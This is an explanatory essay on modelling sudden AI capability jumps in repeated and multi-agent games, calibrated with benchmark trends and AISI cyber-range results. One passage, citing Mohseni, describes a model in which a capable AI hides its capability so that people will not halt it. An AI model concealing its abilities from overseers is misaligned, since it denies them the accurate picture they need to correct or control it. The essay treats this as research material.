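# Modelling sudden capability jumps in repeated and multi-agent games, and testing whether cooperation survives them

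## What holds cooperation together in a repeated game, and what it means for it to survive

A repeated game models parties who interact repeatedly and can base their actions on what the others did before. Game theorists use it to explain how self-interested parties can keep an agreement with no court or police to enforce it, because a party that cheats gains now but loses the others' cooperation later. Common examples are price setting by two rival firms and arms spending by two rival states. The standard models assume that each party's abilities stay fixed throughout the game. A capability jump, which breaks that assumption, is a large rise in what one or more parties can do, completed so fast that the others make at most one decision while it happens.

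The question comes up for AI because parties may have to keep agreements while their relative capabilities change quickly. Two developers might promise each other to test new models before release, or two states might agree to limit military uses of AI, and either side could then pull far ahead within months. AI agents that act for different owners face a similar problem. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. They list the difficulty of making credible commitments among the main risk factors. They add that aligning each agent with its owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge, so a theory of self-interested players is relevant even to well-behaved agents.

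### The prisoner's dilemma and the threshold of 0.5

The simplest model of an agreement worth breaking is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (keep the agreement) or defect (break it). With the payoffs that most studies use, one player receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

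A player gets more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Two self-interested players who meet once therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Repeated Games*, an online textbook chapter, uses these payoffs in an example of two construction firms bidding on city contracts. If both bid high, both earn good margins, but each is tempted to undercut the other.

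Repetition does not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since both can foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this argument, called backward induction, and an extension by Becker and Cudd. In the extension, cooperation breaks down even without a known last round if both players can work out a round from which the future will be worth too little to deter them from defecting. This matters for any upheaval the players can foresee.

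Where players foresee no such round, cooperation depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in the next round counts as δ today, a payoff of 1 in the round after that as δ², and so on. δ combines a player's patience with the chance of another round. A player who values next round's payoff at 95% of today's, and who thinks the game will continue with probability 0.9, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics is much the same whether δ reflects patience or the chance of another round. It still helps to record the two separately, because a capability jump could change the chance of another round without changing a player's patience.

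The simplest strategy that supports cooperation is grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, and defect for ever after. Suppose the other player follows it. Cooperating in every round is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

Defecting today brings 5 at once and then, because both players defect from the next round on, 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is an equilibrium if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so to δ ≥ 0.5. The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the general condition:

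δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the one-off gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus the loss per round of punishment. Delaying the defection does not change the comparison, because the future looks the same from every round in which both players have cooperated so far.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which cooperation in every round is an equilibrium. At δ = 0.75, cooperating is worth 12 and defecting 8. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the agreement fails. The requirement of 0.5 is not very demanding. If the players are perfectly patient and δ is only the chance of another round, it corresponds to a game expected to last two rounds. A different punishment could not lower the requirement. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) note in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey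 of laboratory experiments, that grim trigger is the strongest punishment available in this game.

### The folk theorem and its fixed game

The threshold is an instance of the folk theorem. Roughly, if players care enough about the future, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could force them down to. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) proved an early version in which players respond to a breach by switching to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, as they do under grim trigger. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) used harsher punishments to support a wider range of outcomes. Its result covers all two-player games, and games with more players under a technical condition that lets players reward those who carry out a punishment.

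A player's guaranteed payoff, or minmax, is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, and the most the player can secure whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above it is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. Fudenberg and Maskin call it the reservation value and observe that no equilibrium can give a player a lower average payoff, whether or not the game is repeated.

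Both versions of the theorem hold for subgame-perfect equilibria. A Nash equilibrium requires only that the players' strategies are best replies to each other as the game unfolds. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept that Reinhard Selten defended in 1975, they must remain best replies after every history, including one in which somebody has cheated. This rules out empty threats. The threat in grim trigger is credible because after a defection each player expects the other to defect for ever, and defecting against such an opponent earns 1 while cooperating earns 0. A threat to answer any breach by ruining both sides is empty if the injured party would do better to ignore the breach.

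The theorem is of limited use for predicting play because the game has so many equilibria. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this "an embarrassment of riches". Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, and patient players have many others to choose from.

The more serious difficulty for capability jumps is the assumption that players face the same game in every round, with the same actions and payoffs. The derivation of 0.5 summed payoffs of 3 and 1 over infinitely many rounds, and a jump changes those payoffs partway through. Replacing repetition with another enforcement device does not remove the assumption. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, proves a similar result for contracts and for mediators to whom players can delegate their moves, but its proof also assumes a single fixed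 game.

In a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953), the game can change between rounds. Each round's payoffs depend on a state, which can change by chance or because of what the players did. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* gives a small example with two states. Both are prisoner's dilemmas, but cooperating benefits the other player more in one state than in the other. Under one transition rule, the players are in the richer state next round only if both have just cooperated.

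How much of the folk theorem carries over depends on whether the state can change back. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, extend it to stochastic games in which players see only imperfect signals of each other's actions, provided that no single player can make any state unreachable. Dutta had proved it in 1995 for players who observe actions directly. But if a change is irreversible, one deviation can permanently alter the payoffs available to everyone, and players can reason backwards from the point of no return, which they can't really do in an ordinary repeated game.

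Fudenberg and Yamamoto give technological innovation as one example of a changing state, and it may or may not meet their condition. If the party left behind can catch up whatever the leader does, the old balance can return and the theorem may still apply. If the leader can use its advantage to block the other's progress permanently, the theorem does not apply, however patient the players are.

### Three meanings of survival

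Saying that cooperation survived a capability jump can mean that cooperation is still an equilibrium, that the players actually continue or resume cooperating, or that they cooperate on the same terms as before. An agreement can survive in one of these senses but not in another.

To check whether cooperation is still an equilibrium, the modeller recomputes the critical discount factor from the new payoffs and compares it with the players' δ. If the players are no longer alike, each has their own threshold, and cooperation requires both to meet theirs. A small change can reverse the result. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium at any δ below one half, but cooperation in every round becomes possible at exactly one half.

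The equilibrium condition only partly predicts whether people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. In the first repeated game that subjects played, 51% cooperated in the opening round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 34% where it could not. By the seventh game the figures were 49% and 14%. With experience, cooperation fell sharply where it could not be an equilibrium and barely changed where it could. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experimental paper by Dal Bó and Fréchette, concluded that being a possible equilibrium action is necessary for cooperation to arise with experience. The pooled data fit that conclusion well, but they also show that the condition is not sufficient.

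Part of the reason is that the threshold, (T − R) / (T − P), leaves out S, the payoff for being exploited. A player who is unsure of the other has good reason to worry about S. In one small treatment, with 20 subjects and a δ of 0.75, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo used payoffs equivalent to the ones above, except that S was −15 on the same scale. The critical discount factor was still 0.5, well below δ, so cooperation was an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette single the treatment out for its very low level of cooperation. A capability jump that only made betrayal far more damaging to the weaker side would likewise leave the result of the equilibrium test unchanged.

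A stricter condition, risk dominance, takes this fear into account. It requires that grim trigger be the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If S is −15 instead of 0, it rises to 0.9. In the pooled data, 56% of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh game where the condition held, and 16% where it did not. Risk dominance predicts cooperation better than the equilibrium condition does, but defection remained common in some treatments that met it.

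Little of this evidence concerns a change in the game after cooperation has begun. In the closest case in the survey, Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs for the same subjects, at a δ of 0.75, so that mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium. Cooperation fell quickly and sharply. Players can also cooperate when their strategies are not in equilibrium. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, how they would respond to each possible outcome of the previous round, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, four of the five resulting strategies are fully cooperative against a copy of themselves, but only two of the five are equilibria. Cooperation that is not an equilibrium may end once a player finds a more profitable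 response.

Cooperation is harder to restore after a breakdown than to maintain. Under grim trigger, one defection, or one misread signal during a confusing transition, ends it permanently. Players who could talk would be tempted to start afresh, since punishment lowers each player's payoff by 2 per round, but if both expect a fresh start, the threat of permanent punishment becomes a much weaker deterrent. Calculating an equilibrium does not show how real players resolve this, so modellers run direct trials with people or language models and simulate populations that learn or evolve. In the simulations, they can measure basins of attraction (the sets of starting points that lead to each equilibrium).

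A jump can also change the terms of cooperation. Suppose it enables one player to secure 4 per round alone. No equilibrium can then give that player only 3, so the old even split cannot continue, however patient the players are. Cooperation can continue only under a new division, if there is one that both sides prefer to conflict. Terms can also shift when guaranteed payoffs don't change. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.4, mutual cooperation in every round is not an equilibrium, but taking turns is. One player defects while the other cooperates, they swap roles each round, and any departure from the pattern triggers permanent defection. This is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.25. At 0.4, the player who defects first gets a discounted average of about 3.6 per round, and the other gets about 1.4. Both do better than the 1 they would get from permanent defection, but the second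 player does far worse than under the old agreement, which gave each player 3. Models of bargaining between a rising and a declining power address this kind of survival, because the parties in them negotiate the division itself.

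## Writing a capability jump into the model

A modeller who puts a capability jump into a repeated game has to decide which numbers the jump changes, how those numbers move from round to round, and which players gain from the jump or know about it. Modellers have no settled way to do this. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for models of mixed human and AI populations, lists how to represent agents with different abilities among the open problems.

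### More capable at what?

The obvious way to make a player more capable is to multiply all of its payoffs. Suppose one player permanently becomes ten times as productive, so that its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 50, 30, 10 and 0. Its critical discount factor is now (50 − 30) / (50 − 10) = 0.5, exactly as before. For any positive factor c,

(cT − cR) / (cT − cP) = (T − R) / (T − P).

Adding the same amount to all four payoffs makes no difference either, because the amount cancels when one payoff is subtracted from another. The player is much richer, but the ratio of the gain from cheating to the loss from punishment stays the same.

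*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) uses this fact to simplify the game. It subtracts P from every payoff and divides by T − P, which sets the temptation payoff to 1 and the mutual defection payoff to 0. In the running example, mutual cooperation becomes r = 0.5 and being exploited becomes −0.25. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium if r + δ − 1 ≥ 0. *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games* (2019) likewise reduces the four payoffs to two measures of how severe the dilemma is. The modeller can check a jump quickly by comparing the normalised payoffs before and after it. If they are the same, the jump is only a change of units.

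The same thing happens in bargaining. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a human population and an AI that divide one unit of resources. The AI's output is its capability multiplied by the share it keeps, but output falls to a fraction θ of that if humans get too little to keep supplying labour and infrastructure. An AI that cares nothing for humans will therefore give up at most 1 − θ of the resources. If it could produce 70% as much without humans, it would give up at most 30%. This limit is the same at any level of capability, because capability multiplies output both with and without human help. Greater capability matters only because Mohseni assumes it also makes the AI more independent, gives it more bargaining power, makes it better able to hurt humans if bargaining fails, and leaves it with less to fear from them.

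That last assumption matters because scaling is no longer neutral when part of the payoff doesn't scale with the rest. Suppose a cheater also pays a fine of 1 for the first breach of an agreement. The temptation payoff falls to 4, and the critical discount factor is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 0.33. If the player's payoffs grow tenfold but the fine stays at 1, the critical discount factor rises to (49 − 30) / (49 − 10) = 0.49, so the fine has lost nearly all its effect.

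*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in learning agents. In MATE, an existing method, agents give each other tokens of a fixed value for cooperating. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, a token must be worth at least 1 to secure cooperation, and multiplying the payoffs by ten raises that minimum to 10. When payoffs changed during training, agents with tokens fixed at 1 became markedly less cooperative in all but one combination of game and payoff change, although the dilemma had not changed. Agents that set their incentives based on current differences in reward kept cooperating, apart from brief dips.

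The cancellation holds only for a test run after the payoffs have grown. A player who expects them to grow tenfold next round already has more to lose from a breakdown in cooperation, so expected growth changes incentives before it happens. Simulated agents may also respond to scale even where, in theory, it should not matter. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied both players' payoffs by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation by Claude Haiku 4.5 varied by 0.08 across the ten scales, and cooperation by Grok 4.20 varied by 0.64, from 0.27 to 0.91. They also show that larger payoffs strengthen selection for defection in finite populations whose members copy more successful players with a fixed sensitivity to payoffs. A simulation of a capability jump therefore needs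 a run in which only the scale changes.

### Where capability enters

In the running example, the effect of giving one player an extra point depends on which payoff it is added to. Raising T from 5 to 6 increases that player's critical discount factor from 0.5 to 0.6. Raising P from 1 to 2 instead increases it to 0.67, and raising R from 3 to 4 lowers it to 0.25. If all four payoffs rise by 1, it stays at 0.5.

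A jump that makes exploitation more profitable, such as a tool that lets one firm take a rival's customers before the rival can respond, should be modelled as a rise in T. If T goes above 6, the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating in every round (T + S > 2R), and the modeller should check that steady cooperation is still the agreement worth testing. A jump that lets a player manage without its partner, which Mohseni calls independence, should raise P. A jump that makes joint work more productive should raise R, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

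An ability to do harm changes the other player's payoffs. If A becomes able to damage B more during open hostility, B's P falls. With P at 0 and S below 0, B's critical discount factor is 0.4, so B is easier to deter. A better defence raises the defender's own P, so even a purely defensive capability can undermine an agreement by making the punishment for breaking it milder.

A jump that lets a defector do more harm to a cooperating player lowers S, a payoff that the basic threshold omits. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) makes the threshold depend on how sure players are of each other, and shows that S matters unless communication has removed all doubt. With the usual payoffs, a player who is 90% sure that the other is playing grim trigger, and otherwise expects permanent defection, needs a δ of at least 0.51 to cooperate. If S is −15, the minimum rises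 to 0.65. A model of a jump in the capacity for betrayal therefore needs to specify the players' level of trust as well as the new S.

In conflicts that one side can win outright, capability can be modelled as the probability of winning. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, describes a model in which a rising and a declining state divide a territory worth 1 per round, and either can start a war in which the winner takes everything. A state that wins with probability 0.5 and loses 0.1 per round from having fought can secure 0.4 per round on average by fighting. If its probability of winning rises to 0.8, it can secure 0.7. Powell measures power by this guaranteed payoff over the whole remaining game. Counting only the current round would leave out what the winner keeps in later rounds.

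Speed, observation and deception change how long a cheater can go unpunished. If the others need L rounds to notice and respond, the cheater collects T for L rounds, and the condition for cooperation becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The lowest workable δ is the familiar 0.5 at L = 1, 0.71 at L = 2 and 0.87 at L = 5. A player who acts five times between the other players' moves has much the same advantage as one who can hide a breach for five rounds. Better monitoring by the others lowers L and removes this advantage. The advantage doesn't change the payoffs in any single round, so a modeller who looks for capability only in the payoff table would miss it.

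### Paths over time

Let x be the number that the jump changes, x₀ its old value, J the total change and τ (tau) the round in which the change occurs or is centred. The table gives five paths for x.

| Path | Value of x in round t | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Step at a known date | x₀ before round τ; x₀ + J from round τ on | A scheduled release, or a restriction that expires on a fixed date |
| Step at a random date | Starts at x₀; before each new round, moves to x₀ + J with probability q and stays there | A breakthrough that players expect but cannot date |
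| Switching | Moves from x₀ to x₀ + J with probability a, and back with probability b | An advantage that rivals can copy or its owner can lose |
| S-curve | x₀ + J / (1 + e^(−k(t − τ))) | Fast change with a gradual start and finish |
| Ramp | x₀ + J × min(1, max(0, t − τ + 1) / N) | The control: the same total change spread over N rounds |

If the jump has a constant probability q of happening each round, the average wait is 1/q rounds, and the chance that it has happened within t rounds is 1 − (1 − q)^t. If q is 0.1, the average wait is ten rounds and the chance of a jump within ten rounds is 65%. The probability can also vary. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race between two AI firms in which the risk of a disaster is zero while capability stays within a safety threshold, and may rise abruptly as soon as capability passes it. If a jump becomes likely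 only after some earlier advance, a modeller can similarly set q to zero before that advance and raise it afterwards.

In the switching model, x spends a share a / (a + b) of rounds at the higher value in the long run, and each spell there lasts 1/b rounds on average. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the advantage is present a quarter of the time, in spells of about three rounds. Setting b to zero turns the model into a step at a random date. Another special case is a model of civil war by the political scientist James Fearon, which Powell describes. In each round, the government is weak with probability ε and strong otherwise, regardless of what it was in the round before.

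An S-curve with steepness k takes about 4.4/k rounds to go from 10% to 90% of the total change, so k must be at least 4.4 for that part of the change to fit into one round. At k = 0.44 it takes ten rounds, and the path is no longer a jump as defined here. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) defines sharpness as the fastest rate of change divided by the total change, which can be used to compare different paths. Sharpness is k/4 for the S-curve and 1/N for a ramp over N rounds, so an S-curve with k = 0.4 is as sharp at its steepest point as a ramp over ten rounds.

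### The ramp as a control

If cooperation collapses after a step change in capability but survives in a run with no change, the cause could be either the new level of capability or the speed of the change. A third run, with a ramp that moves capability more gradually between the same two levels, separates these explanations.

*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of tipping. In the first, a parameter reaches a level at which the stable state disappears or loses its stability. In the second, a stable state exists throughout, but the parameter changes so fast that the system can't follow it and ends up outside the state's basin of attraction. To isolate the second kind, *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2018) fixes the parameter's start and end values and varies only the speed of the change between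 them. In a two-population model from *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), both populations survive when the parameter changes at a rate of 0.01, and both die out permanently at 0.03.

These results are about ecosystems, and they apply to games only where players adjust with a delay, as learning agents and evolving populations do. The threshold test from the previous section cannot detect an effect of speed because it uses only the payoffs after the change is complete, so it gives the same result for a step and a ramp that end at the same payoffs.

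Speed can still matter to players who calculate perfectly, if they are bargaining over something and cannot commit now to how they will divide it later. In Powell's account of the rising and the declining state, the rising state's chance of winning a war grows by a fixed amount each round for a set number of rounds and then stays constant, which is the ramp in the table. If both states are patient enough, war is certain when the shift per round exceeds their combined cost of fighting. Suppose the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.7, war costs each side 0.05 per round and δ is 0.95. A single shift of 0.4 is far above the combined cost of 0.1, so the declining state fights before it happens. Spreading the shift over ten rounds reduces it to 0.04 per round, which no longer forces a war, although the rising state ends up just as strong.

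Cooperation may collapse even when capability rises gradually. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) reports that in large networks even slow change could cause collapse, and that only a rate of practically zero avoided it. A modeller might therefore test several ramp lengths, such as N = 5, 20 and 100, and look for the length at which the result changes. If cooperation fails only when N is small, the likely cause is the speed of the change, but if it fails at every length, the likely cause is the new capability level.

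A ramp that starts in the same round as the step reaches the new level, x₀ + J, later than the step does, so players spend fewer rounds at that level in a run of fixed length. Counting results only after each path has reached x₀ + J removes most of this difference. Running a second ramp that finishes when the step occurs shows whether the remaining difference matters.

### Who gains and who knows

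A capability jump by only one player can make the players' thresholds diverge. If everyone gains equally, every threshold can rise even if relative power stays the same. Altmann and colleagues applied each payoff change to all agents alike, so their results are evidence about a shared change in conditions but provide little evidence about a jump by one agent.

The model needs at least two probabilities for each player's expectations, the probability that the jump will happen and the probability that it will be used against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), an analysis of how the United States could reassure its rivals about advanced AI, shows why both matter. If rivals are very confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it to overrun them, a credible promise of restraint is hard to make. If they are unsure of either, modest reassurance may be enough to keep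 them from starting a preventive war, even if the military facts are the same.

The other players may also learn of the jump late. A model can include this delay by having them respond in round t to the capability they could see some rounds earlier. Fudenberg and Koh find that a fixed delay of this kind makes restraint harder to sustain. Immediate observation is an especially strong assumption for AI, because an AI may hide its capability. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt an AI they knew was highly capable, and hiding lowers the AI's payoff by a small enough amount, every highly capable AI hides its capability, even if it is well disposed towards people.

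The folk theorem may fail after a permanent jump, so the modeller needs to know whether it applies. Horner, Sugaya and colleagues (2010), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, prove a folk theorem for games in which very patient players' equilibrium payoffs do not depend on the starting state, given a condition on how well signals reveal actions. The modeller can check for this independence by starting the model once before the jump and once after it, and comparing the long-run possibilities. After a permanent jump they usually differ. Fudenberg and Yamamoto mention a reversible case, a firm's know-how, which grows as the firm makes sales and decays as the organisation forgets. They also point out that the state has to contain everything about the past that affects payoffs. For a ramp, the state must therefore record how far the ramp has got.

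In the simplest models, the modeller sets the jump and players cannot affect it. Powell describes the shifts in power in the models he reviews as a "black box", and calls for work on what produces them. A modeller can instead let players' actions change the state or, as Fudenberg and Koh do, make capability the running total of the development speeds that firms choose. The jump then becomes a reward or punishment for players' conduct. In *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019), players' behaviour determines whether they next play a more or a less valuable game. Cooperation can spread even if its benefits are low in both games. Whether it does depends on the difference between them, and a surprisingly small difference can be enough. However, *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) found that one rule, under which only mutual cooperation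 leads to the more valuable game, promoted cooperation in one kind of dilemma and inhibited it in another.

### A full specification

The table lists what a reader needs to repeat a test. In the deliberately small example, one player becomes slightly better at exploiting the other.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The payoff, probability or delay that changes, and whose it is | Player 1's T |
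| Size | Old and new values, and the normalised payoffs | T from 5 to 6; r from 0.5 to 0.4 |
| Path | The formula and its parameters | Step in round 21 |
| Controls | A run with no change, and ramps of equal total size | Ramps over 5, 20 and 100 rounds |
| Who gains | One player, several or all | Player 1 only |
| Expectations | The probability players give to the jump and to its hostile use | Zero for both until round 21 |
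| Observation | The lag before others see the new capability | None |
| Duration | Permanent, or the probability of reversal | Permanent |
| Origin | Imposed, or dependent on which actions | Imposed |
| Held fixed | Everything else that affects the result | δ = 0.55 for both; all other payoffs |

With these values, player 1's critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and passes δ, while player 2's stays at 0.5. Steady cooperation is an equilibrium before round 21 but not after it.

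Changing several payoffs at once can hide a result like this. A more capable system might well raise both T and R, say T from 5 to 7 and R from 3 to 4. The critical discount factor is then (7 − 4) / (7 − 1) = 0.5, so the jump seems to have had no effect. Raising T alone would have increased the factor to 0.67, and raising R alone would have reduced it to 0.25. Payoffs can also interact in ways that are hard to predict. In *Cooperation and Self-Regulation in a Model of Agents Playing Different Games*, swapping the values of T and P turned a population with an intermediate level of cooperation into one with none. Real jumps may well affect several payoffs together, but the modeller should change them one at a time before combining them.

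Another common error is to compare the step only with a run in which nothing changes. Adding a gradual path fixes this only if the total change is the same. Altmann and colleagues tested both a smooth and a stepwise increase in rewards. The smooth increase took rewards from their original level to five times that level, while the stepwise one took them from ten times the original level to 14 times. This was adequate for their purpose, which was to see whether a method could withstand many kinds of change. It can't show whether abrupt change is worse than gradual change, because the smooth increase multiplied rewards by five and the stepwise one by only 1.4.

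A missing assumption about what players expect is harder to spot, because a model can fully specify the payoffs and the capability path and still allow opposite results. Suppose that once capability jumps in round 21, players can expect only defection. Players who don't know the jump is coming have no reason to stop cooperating in round 20, but if they know its date, backward induction rules out cooperation from round 1.

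## Setting the size and speed of the jump from data on AI progress

The example above raises one payoff from 5 to 6 in a single round. Whether real AI progress is that abrupt depends on how one measures it. Scores averaged over many tasks have mostly risen steadily, while a few hard tasks have gone from impossible to routine between one model and the next.

### Measures that rise steadily

The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known steady measure, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a professional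 two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. The doubling time depends on the tasks and the period. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole record stayed at about 196 days.

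Other measures show a change of slope, in which progress speeds up without a jump in level. The sharpest change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the training that turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

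In a game with a change of slope, capability grows by g₁ per round until round τ and by g₂ per round after it. The control run keeps g₁ throughout. N rounds after τ, the two runs differ in capability by N(g₂ − g₁), so the gap starts at zero and widens.

How long the faster slope should last depends on its cause. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI released two years of stored-up research at once after failing to scale up pretraining. If that is right, the slope in the model should fall back after some rounds. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the slope should stay high or steepen.

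The factor of seven does not apply to capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training whose effects loss does not measure, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

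Broader indices show milder accelerations that begin at different dates. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, whose leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Anthropic's version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a METR investigation quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four metrics and found none in one of them, which is built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A modeller should therefore be wary of taking the date of a break from a single metric.

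The shape of the jump can also depend on which models an observer can see. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who sees only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the company's unreleased models turns that single step into a sustained acceleration. A game between developers may therefore need one path for a developer's actual capability and another for the capability its rivals can see.

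### An abrupt result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. In December 2026, AISI announced that two had. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

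The conditions favoured the attacker. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the result is better evidence of what they can do once inside a network than of whether they could get in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no security team was watching the network. These conditions limit what the test implies about real companies. They matter less for the shape of progress, though a network without the error might have resisted the models for longer.

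The change between the same generations looks much smaller on a different set of tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, the hardest category. The jump a modeller puts in would therefore depend on the tests used, ranging from enormous with only the AISI result to none with only the elite challenges.

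### How steady progress produces sudden results

Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often made the improvement look abrupt. A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers shows no progress until the model is almost perfect, but scores for the same outputs often rise smoothly when partial credit is given.

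Scoring cannot fully explain more recent surprises. Irregular's results average over many challenges and still show success at least doubling at every level below elite. A smooth underlying measure has not made new abilities predictable either. OpenAI reports that its models began producing major mathematical results at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

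Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose an attack takes 32 necessary steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p and cannot retry. It succeeds with probability p³², which is 19% at p = 0.95 and 85% at p = 0.995. A gain of less than five percentage points when scoring single steps therefore appears as a more than fourfold increase in success when scoring whole attacks.

The number 32 comes from The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI plots the average number of steps each model completes on it, which shows progress long before any model finishes. Even the success rates for complete attacks on the earlier networks passed through intermediate values. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 and a harder network in 3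 of 10.

Independent steps would give an S-curve like this one, but they make it harder to explain how models could go from never succeeding on Zero Energy to always succeeding in one generation, because the error rate per step would have to fall very far. A single obstacle that a model either can or cannot overcome explains the jump more easily. METR has evidence that many tasks behave like this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third. The horizon can still rise smoothly, because it averages over many tasks that flip from failure to success at different times.

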